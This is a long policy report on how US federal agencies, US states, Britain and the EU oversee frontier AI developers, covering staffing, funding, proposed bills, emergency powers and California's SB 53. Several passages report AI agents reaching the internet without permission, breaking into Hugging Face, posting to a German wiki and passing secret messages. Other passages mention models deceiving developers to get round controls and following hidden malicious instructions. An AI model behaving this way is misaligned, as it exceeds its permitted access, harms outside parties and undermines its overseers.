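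Pay was only one of the AI Office's hiring difficulties in 2025. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant about nine months after applications closed in December 2024, and the safety unit also had no head. Staff must be EU citizens, and officials feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe had few suitable experts. Many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

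AISI avoided several of these problems by design. Its founders freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure, it can pay more than normal government rates, and many of its technical jobs are open to people of nearly all nationalities. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, much of it as a special allowance for technical skills. That is still a small fraction of what a top AI developer pays, yet AISI built a technical staff of more than 100. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

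AISI's record suggests that a government does not have to match private pay if it hires quickly and offers interesting work. But AISI has some advantage over the AI Office in recruiting. Many of its staff, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute pointed out, can concentrate on advanced models without regulatory duties, and a scientist may find testing an unreleased model more attractive than checking whether a company has filed the right documents. The AI Office has still attracted good people despite its rules, including researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI itself.

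Officials who judge whether a model could help with a biological or chemical weapon may need to read secret material, which requires a security clearance. Background checks can take months, and the United States generally clears only its own citizens, which excludes many of the foreign researchers who work in American AI. An agency can partly avoid these problems by giving secret work to a small cleared team and the rest to other staff, as long as the two groups can still exchange conclusions.

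A legal cap could also limit how many experts an agency hires. In June 2026, a US House committee debated a bill to give CAISSI a permanent legal basis. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, proposed lifting a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the agency could employ. He withdrew the proposal after acknowledging that the right number was still unclear, according to Roll Call.

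Agencies also compete with one another for staff. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, and the AI Office had recruited one of its specialists from AISI. Such moves spread knowledge between allies but do not increase the number of experts in government.

Staff moves between agencies and developers are harder to judge. Somebody who has trained a frontier model knows where to look for problems, and a ban on hiring former employees would exclude many of the best candidates. But an official who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing the company. Governments can reduce the conflict by making recruits sell their shares in developers, keeping them away from cases that involve a former employer, and imposing a waiting period before they move to a company they have examined. Long waiting periods make the job less attractive, so an agency that imposes them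 may have to pay higher salaries.

### Who should pay for oversight?

CAISI, which is part of NIST, depends on money that Congress votes every year. This gives elected representatives regular control, but the process is slow. Congress did not finish the fiscal 2026 budget until January, months after the year had begun. By June 2026, according to Gates and Szakal, NIST was spending that year's money, waiting for Congress to decide on 2027 and preparing its request for 2028. An agency that discovers in spring that it needs ten times as much computing power cannot easily wait for the next budget.

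Annual budgets also let politicians attach their own aims to the money. The White House's request for CAISI would fund tests of cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers, as well as work to promote American AI and the country's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An agency that has to help an industry sell its products may hesitate to publish bad news about them.

The increase to $28 million is not secure. It is part of a budget that would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. Obernolte's bill would authorise only $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew that amendment too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the figure later.

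Supporters of a larger budget include some of the companies that CAISSI tests. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and backing for CAISSI. In April 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, including universities and software companies, asked the House of Representatives to raise funding for NIST and CAISSI (ARI, 2026). Such support may help CAISSI get a bigger budget, but if it needs the companies it tests to lobby for it, it is not fully independent of them.

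Britain's multi-year settlement gives AISI more stability, so its managers can offer longer contracts and plan large experiments without arguing for their budget each year. But AISI is a directorate of DSIT with no separate legal existence, so ministers can change its priorities or leadership even if they leave its budget alone. A later government can also rewrite the settlement.

Governments can also fund a regulator by charging the industry it oversees. By law, the US nuclear regulator recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on companies. The FDA gets nearly half of its money from fees, including about two-thirds of its money for regulating human medicines. Drug fees began in 1992 and allowed the FDA to hire more reviewers and make decisions faster. But Congress has to renew them every five years, after talks between the FDA and the industry over how quickly the agency should work.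 Critics think these talks encourage the FDA to treat drug companies as customers.

Frontier developers could easily afford a fee. A $100 million budget split among five companies would cost each $20 million a year, while developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions. How the fee is calculated matters more than its size. The EU charges large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but caps the charge at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit. A charge on AI developers with a similar cap would raise nothing from a company that makes a loss, as OpenAI does. A fee for each test would let developers reduce the agency's income by submitting fewer models.

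A fixed levy, based on a company's revenue or the computing power it uses, would avoid both problems. With only five payers, each would supply a fifth of the budget, so the law would have to deny them any say over the amount or how the agency spends it. If legislators set the levy for several years at a time, neither a company nor an angry politician could quickly cut off the money. Legislators would give up some control, and would need audits to check that the agency was not wasting the money.

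### Measuring a country's readiness

A budget does not show whether a country has the rules and institutions to use it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) attempts a broader measure. Qiao of Renmin University in Beijing, Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the study for the World Internet Conference, with contributors that included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution.

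The study covers 24 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, France and India, and uses public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It has six dimensions:

- institutions, including laws, regulators and technical standards
- the technical ability to research risks and test models
- checks on whether companies do what they have promised
- watching for new dangers and responding to incidents
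- accountability, including who is responsible for agents and open models
- cooperation with other countries, training and public involvement

These dimensions contain 22 indicators, each based on several yes-or-no questions. Researchers then placed every country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The top two tiers mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements".

Countries had made more progress on institutions than on practical controls. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting technical standards, and more than half had them for coordinating between agencies. Fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for adversarial tests and safety audits, about a quarter for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy AI. High-income countries were better prepared overall. Qiao and colleagues link the uneven progress on testing to its need for specialist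 teams, tools and steady investment, which is consistent with the difficulties CAISSI and the AI Office have had.

One strength of the method is that a country cannot reach the top tier for its laws without evidence that officials have acted against a particular AI product. But it measures little about the size or quality of an agency. On the question of whether a country has a public budget for AI governance, $10 million gets the same "yes" as £66 million. A country also gets credit if any domestic institution publishes adversarial tests, so it can score well on testing because its companies test their own systems.

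The researchers also recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, which penalises secretive governments and those with poor websites. They counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy but did not assess the AI Office separately. They published no overall scores or rankings and warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement of any country. The study is therefore useful for finding common gaps, but it cannot show whether the US, the UK or the EU is best equipped to oversee a frontier developer.

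## How well can the US federal government oversee frontier developers?

The US government is better placed than any other to oversee frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States, so federal officials can question their executives under oath, search their offices with a warrant and fine them through the courts. The government also employs nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers, and testing frontier models requires that kind of knowledge. But Congress has passed no general law on the safety of these models, and the agency that tests them has lost two directors in 2026.

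### What the government can compel

The federal government has broad powers over companies in any industry. Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to answer questions about its business, and in September 2025 it ordered OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Google's parent and three other companies to answer questions about the effects of companion chatbots on children. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in his plan to make developers report their safety tests, and President Trump could revive that plan without asking Congress. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, and it used this power to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026.

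Congress wrote none of these laws with frontier AI in mind. No federal statute requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities, report losing control of a model, or get permission before releasing one. An agency can investigate if it suspects a problem, but developers have no general duty to report information that would alert it to one.

Testing before release therefore depends on developers' consent. Trump's June 2026 executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, provides for a 30-day testing window and classified testing. It directs federal agencies but places no duty on private companies, and a president can revoke it in a day.

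Some tests have to be secret because examiners need classified knowledge to judge a model's answers. Independent scientists cannot repeat these tests. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret computing environment. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, OpenAI proposes giving the government's AI testing centre access to classified computers and requiring other agencies to lend it specialists and data.

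Developers are also not entirely free to refuse voluntary tests. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic less than two weeks after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. A developer that knows officials can act against it this way has a reason to cooperate with tests that no law requires. But this pressure is crude. The developer cannot know in advance what will satisfy officials, and officials still have no right to the particular records or model versions they need.

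### Three names in three years

The centre that does most of this testing began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Vice-President Kamala Harris announced in November 2023. The Biden administration placed it in NIST, an agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

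The institute's first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. It continued to do some useful testing. In July 2025, CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In September, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

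The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI.

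Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, dates the start of this shift to about April, when Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts come from different sources and agree that control is moving towards the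 White House, though the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others reply that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because a small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore. If its testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they need to reach a person who can act quickly.

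CAISSI had moved closer to the president, but in November its budget was still only $10 million a year. Ending public reports may do more harm than the new reporting line. When the centre published its findings, outsiders could compare them with other tests of the same model and notice if they looked too favourable. Now nobody outside the government can tell whether the White House influences the results.

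Several other officials share responsibility for AI. Trump has set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that agreed on a timetable with the signatories of the White House Accord, and in October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as his AI czar. He has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks. These steps bring AI more attention at the top of government, but Trump has not given any of these officials the job of making a reluctant developer hand over a model. As of early November, according to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor companies' compliance with the accord.

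### What the main proposals would change

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace consent with legal duties. The most detailed are in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

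On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a revised version of the part on frontier models. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz proposed a new AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. OpenAI's blueprint sets out what the company would accept.

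| Proposal | Who must disclose what | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Developers with revenue above $500m a year publish a safety policy and follow it; all but the smallest developers report serious incidents within 15 days | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | No section on emergency orders | Up to $1m per violation per day |
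| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers that have spent at least $1bn on AI in three years publish a policy and follow it, and send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use; all frontier developers report serious incidents within 72 hours | Private auditors; the largest developers need a licensed one, which reports at least every six months | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Up to $1m per violation per day; up to $10m a day, and possible prison, for defying an emergency order |
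| Warner and Schatz's bill, September | Frontier developers adopt safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger | The AI Safety Board, which gets access at least 45 days before release | Roll Call mentions no power to block a release | Roll Call mentions none |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Companies publish safety policies and test findings, and report serious incidents involving released models | CAISI, before release of the most capable models; certified private assessors at intervals | Nobody; CAISI only recommends changes | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount |

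On about 26 May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack in July, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as a reportable incident, the company would have had to tell the government by about 29 May under the FRONTIER Act, 10 June under the earlier draft and 25 June under Warner and Schatz's bill, all before the attack. But the FRONTIER Act's deadline runs only from when a developer has learned enough to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet formed such a belief, since its leaders did not know what the team had seen.

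OpenAI's own blueprint would have been less useful in this case. It calls for companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models", but most of the activity in the attack came from an internal research model. It does call for outside assessments of powerful internal models, but only periodic ones.

Another weakness of the blueprint is that a developer may release a model without penalty if CAISI misses the legal deadline for evaluating it, even for lack of staff or computers. This rule would protect companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it would also make the safeguard depend on CAISI's budget. On $10 million a year, CAISI could fully evaluate perhaps two models, so many others might reach the public untested. OpenAI does propose to build up CAISI and make evaluations compulsory only once it has enough expertise and capacity.

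The bills also differ in how they define a frontier model. The two House bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise that threshold but not lower it, so the law would miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. Warner's earlier Secure A.I. Development Act, whose text the U.S. Senate (2026) published in July, instead covers any model good enough at certain tasks to pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. That definition fits the danger better, but a developer can't always tell whether a model meets it until somebody has tested the model. The bill would partly address this by requiring companies to give the National Security Agency the weights of frontier models at least 21 days before release and fining those that refuse at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I.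 Development Act of 2026* (2026).

### Who should be able to stop a model?

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed answer. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If such a risk is imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The process would have several steps:

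1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The secretary must decide within 30 days of that request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary must publish a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days and is renewable.
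4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

This would be a clear improvement on the order against Anthropic, which the government never published. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president could still try to restrict a model through export controls by citing another reason, such as espionage.

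Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants "independent judges" to have a role. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published on 16 October, comes closer to his view. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House would have a harder time pressuring a judge than a cabinet member, whom the president can dismiss. But the government would have to explain the technical evidence to the judge while the danger continued. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and justify its decision later. That suits a real emergency better, but it gives a developer little protection during the first weeks if the secretary is wrong or acting in bad faith.

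Neither power would have done much about the incidents of summer 2026, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and left messages on a German wiki did not come close to killing 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. For such cases, the FRONTIER Act relies on auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions are acceptable. The bill defines precautions as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that promised enormous medical advances could therefore pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, and the people at risk might not be the ones who benefit.

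The fines matter less to developers with more revenue. The strictest auditing rules apply to companies with more than $5 billion of revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be more than a fifth of the revenue of a company that only just qualified, but about 2% of the revenue of one ten times as large. The $10 million daily fine for ignoring an emergency order would be harder to dismiss, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

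Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one before Congress, partly because it would not require evaluators to be licensed. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. In November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger measures in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

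That waiting period addresses internal deployment, which a test before public release can miss. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, dismissed the outline as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would shape the rules to its own advantage. But Amodei's plan would also slow Anthropic down, and Congress could exempt smaller companies from it.

### How one senator stopped a bill

Warner tried to get his and Schatz's bill, which did not yet have a number, through the Senate on 29 September, the day the companies signed the accord at the White House. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without a committee or a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, so the request failed. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner expected Congress to stay away from Washington until after the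 elections on 3 November.

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted federal rules to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws, described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. The Senate never voted on the bill, so his objection does not show that most senators opposed it. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing.

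Cruz had more influence than his single objection suggests because, as chair of the Commerce Committee, he decides which AI bills it considers. He had been negotiating his own bill with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described those talks as the most likely route to a law that year. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators had discussed imposing a duty of care on developers, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state laws. By the end of September the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that he was "frustrated" and that his committee could consider a bill only after the elections.

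In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson also strongly influences which bills reach a vote. In mid-September, some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). After the White House meeting, Johnson praised the companies' promises but did not commit to any legislation. The FRONTIER Act was before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

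The parties agree on more than this deadlock suggests. The House Science Committee voted unanimously in June to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants mandatory tests before release. His 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have put the Energy Department in charge of them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Members agree more readily that the government should test models than on who may act on the results and whether states may keep their own rules.

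### China and campaign money

Cruz and the Trump administration have cited competition with China as a reason to avoid strict rules, but most of the proposals do not require a long pause. Warner and Schatz's board would need access to a model 45 days before release, and a company could use that time for its own final tests. No law required Anthropic to wait, but it took longer than 45 days to go from using Mythos Preview internally to releasing a similar model. The China argument is stronger against Amodei's delay of 60 to 90 days, because it would slow the research itself.

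The AI industry has also spent heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours light national rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards. Critics of Anthropic can object that this money also buys influence for a company with a stake in the rules.

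Companies also lobby lawmakers directly. Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than twice CAISI's annual budget, though much of that lobbying concerned other subjects.

Nobody knows how much this money has changed. A politician may receive it because he already agreed with the donor, and Cruz's views on regulation fit his wider opposition to federal bureaucracy. In October Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future was struggling while committees that favour safety rules gained ground. Some of the industry's leaders also want regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings in September as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". That makes it hard to blame Congress's inaction on lobbying alone. But the companies disagree about what a law should say, which gives undecided members a reason to wait.

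### What the 2026 elections can change

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted for every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate. A month earlier, industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress, according to *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026). The old Congress keeps its powers until 3 January 2027. Schatz wanted it to take up AI in those last weeks, and Cruz had said that his committee could act only then. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January dies, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate bills would have to reintroduce them.

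In January the majority in each chamber chooses its committee chairs. If Democrats held the Senate, Cruz would no longer decide what the Commerce Committee considers. A Democratic majority in either chamber could also issue subpoenas without Republican support. It could demand CAISI's unpublished test results, or ask the accord's signatories for their auditors' findings. The White House could resist by claiming some material is confidential, but developers would have less protection against a subpoena.

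Writing new duties into law is harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto them until his term ends in January 2029, unless two-thirds of both chambers vote to override him. Any frontier AI law passed before then will therefore almost certainly need support from both parties, whereas a new majority could start questioning developers in January 2027.

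## Can US states regulate frontier developers on their own?

While Congress argued, several states passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that also requires independent audits, as Dunne (2026) explains in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

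California has the most leverage of any state because many developers have their offices and staff there. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called California one of the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers by law.

### What the two laws require

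Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's law originally used a different test and much higher fines, but the state amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

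| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What developers publish | Large ones: a safety framework, reviewed every year. All: a report on each new model before release | Much the same; large developers must also register with the state |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours |
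| Protection for staff who report danger | Special protection for staff who work on serious risks | General state whistleblower law |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | Attorney general and DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one, in cases the attorney general brings |

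The California deadlines come from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and most of the New York details come from EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

SB 53 partly covers internal deployment. In its framework, a large developer must assess catastrophic risks from models that only its own staff use, although it may redact trade secrets and security details, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of those assessments.

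California's law forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who warn the authorities of a serious danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. That answers part of the complaint in the open letter *A Right to Warn*. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer who found AI agents' secret messages while repairing a server might not qualify. New York's older, less specialised labour law is broader on this point, because it protects any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

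### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials nevertheless concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

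- somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The agents injured nobody, which rules out the first and third categories. The attack was also far too small to count as a catastrophe, which the law defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. The fourth category fits better, but a prosecutor would have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

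Legislators created part of this gap deliberately. An analysis by the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Narrow definitions spare a small office from reading thousands of trivial reports, but they also exclude near misses, which can show an overseer a weakness before anyone dies from it.

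In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But its proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack but probably not the agents' posts on the German wiki, which anyone could edit. Newsom's September order asked officials to consider a wider definition covering a range of loss-of-control incidents. New York has borrowed some of California's key definitions, so its shorter deadline may make no difference to incidents of this kind.

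### A thin public record

By early December 2026 California had announced no penalty under SB 53 and had not published the number of incident reports it had received. The law exempts incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports from public-records requests, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill. The first anonymised summaries are due by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Until then, an outsider cannot tell whether developers had no reportable incidents, failed to report them, or reported them to officials who dealt with them quietly.

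One watchdog has already used the published documents to challenge a developer. In May, OpenAI issued the framework that SB 53 requires, which promised to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases and accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate internal framework, but the Midas Project objects that that framework does not cover loss of control.

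The dispute shows that publication can let outsiders do some of a regulator's work, but only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty. Even if all three accusations were proved, the fines would total at most $3 million. The maximum fine for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's.

New York is still hiring staff to oversee frontier developers. DIGIT, the state's AI oversight office, got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, and began registering developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, which has a leader but not yet a full staff. New York has solved the funding problem that troubles federal testers by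 requiring large developers to pay for the state's oversight through a special charge.

Few other states could copy this quickly. In a November survey of state technology chiefs, reported in StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. Most of those officials manage their own government's use of AI, which is easier than examining a developer like OpenAI.

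### What a lawsuit can uncover

State attorneys general have so far achieved more with old laws than with new ones. OpenAI began as a charity, and California supervises charitable assets, so when the company wanted to restructure, Attorney General Rob Bonta spent a year and a half investigating and negotiating. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions, including promises to prioritise safety and to stay in California. No other leading developer has this history, so the same method will not work on the others.

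After the Hugging Face attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation, and on 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November he sued. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the suit, Bonta also alleges that the company's safety claims are deceptive and that the company is a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably harms the community.

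Other states have focused on ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In September, Florida also asked a court to stop new model development without independent safeguards.

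For now, California can learn more about a single incident by suing a developer than by regulating it. If Bonta's case goes ahead, his lawyers can demand internal messages and question engineers under oath, and a judge can punish anyone who refuses. The lawyers could establish who at OpenAI saw the warnings in May and June and why the hacking tests continued. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so the office mostly reads what developers send.

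In a lawsuit, lawyers can demand only evidence that bears on their claims. A case about a hacking test gives them no grounds to examine how the company checks a different model for biological dangers. The judge cannot run tests and must choose between the two sides' experts. Much of the evidence may stay under seal, and a settlement can end the case before trial. A regulator with inspection powers could ask every developer the same questions each quarter, compare the answers, and act before an accident.

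Courts are also slow. In 2000 a California county sued makers of lead paint, and other local governments later joined the case. They won on public nuisance, but the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, as Florida wants, but would have to decide which safeguards were good enough and keep revisiting that decision as the models changed. The judge would have no technical staff, and would have authority only over the companies in the case.

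### California's own doubts about its capacity

SB 53 grew out of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in which Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "trust but verify" approach. They recommended that developers disclose more about their risks, that the state collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers, that third parties check companies' assessments, and that lawmakers look beyond computing power when deciding which models to cover. SB 53 adopted the disclosure, the incident reporting and some of the whistleblower protection, but left out most of the verification. A developer must describe the role of any outside evaluators but need not hire any. The definition of a frontier model still depends on computing power, though a state department must review it every year.

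The emphasis on third parties makes sense for a state that has no counterpart to AISI or CAISI. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, said California still needed to get better at evaluating models and ensure that it received enough information about serious incidents. The later careers of people who worked on the guide illustrate how hard it is for the state to attract the expertise it needs. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another joined Anthropic and an adviser joined OpenAI.

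Newsom now wants the state to do much more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, recommends baseline standards written by the state and independent testing from training to deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. No federal agency has powers this strong under a law written for AI. California would need legislation to create them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. It would also need people who can recognise an emergency from a developer's logs. Under Newsom's September order, officials have until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving outside verifiers.

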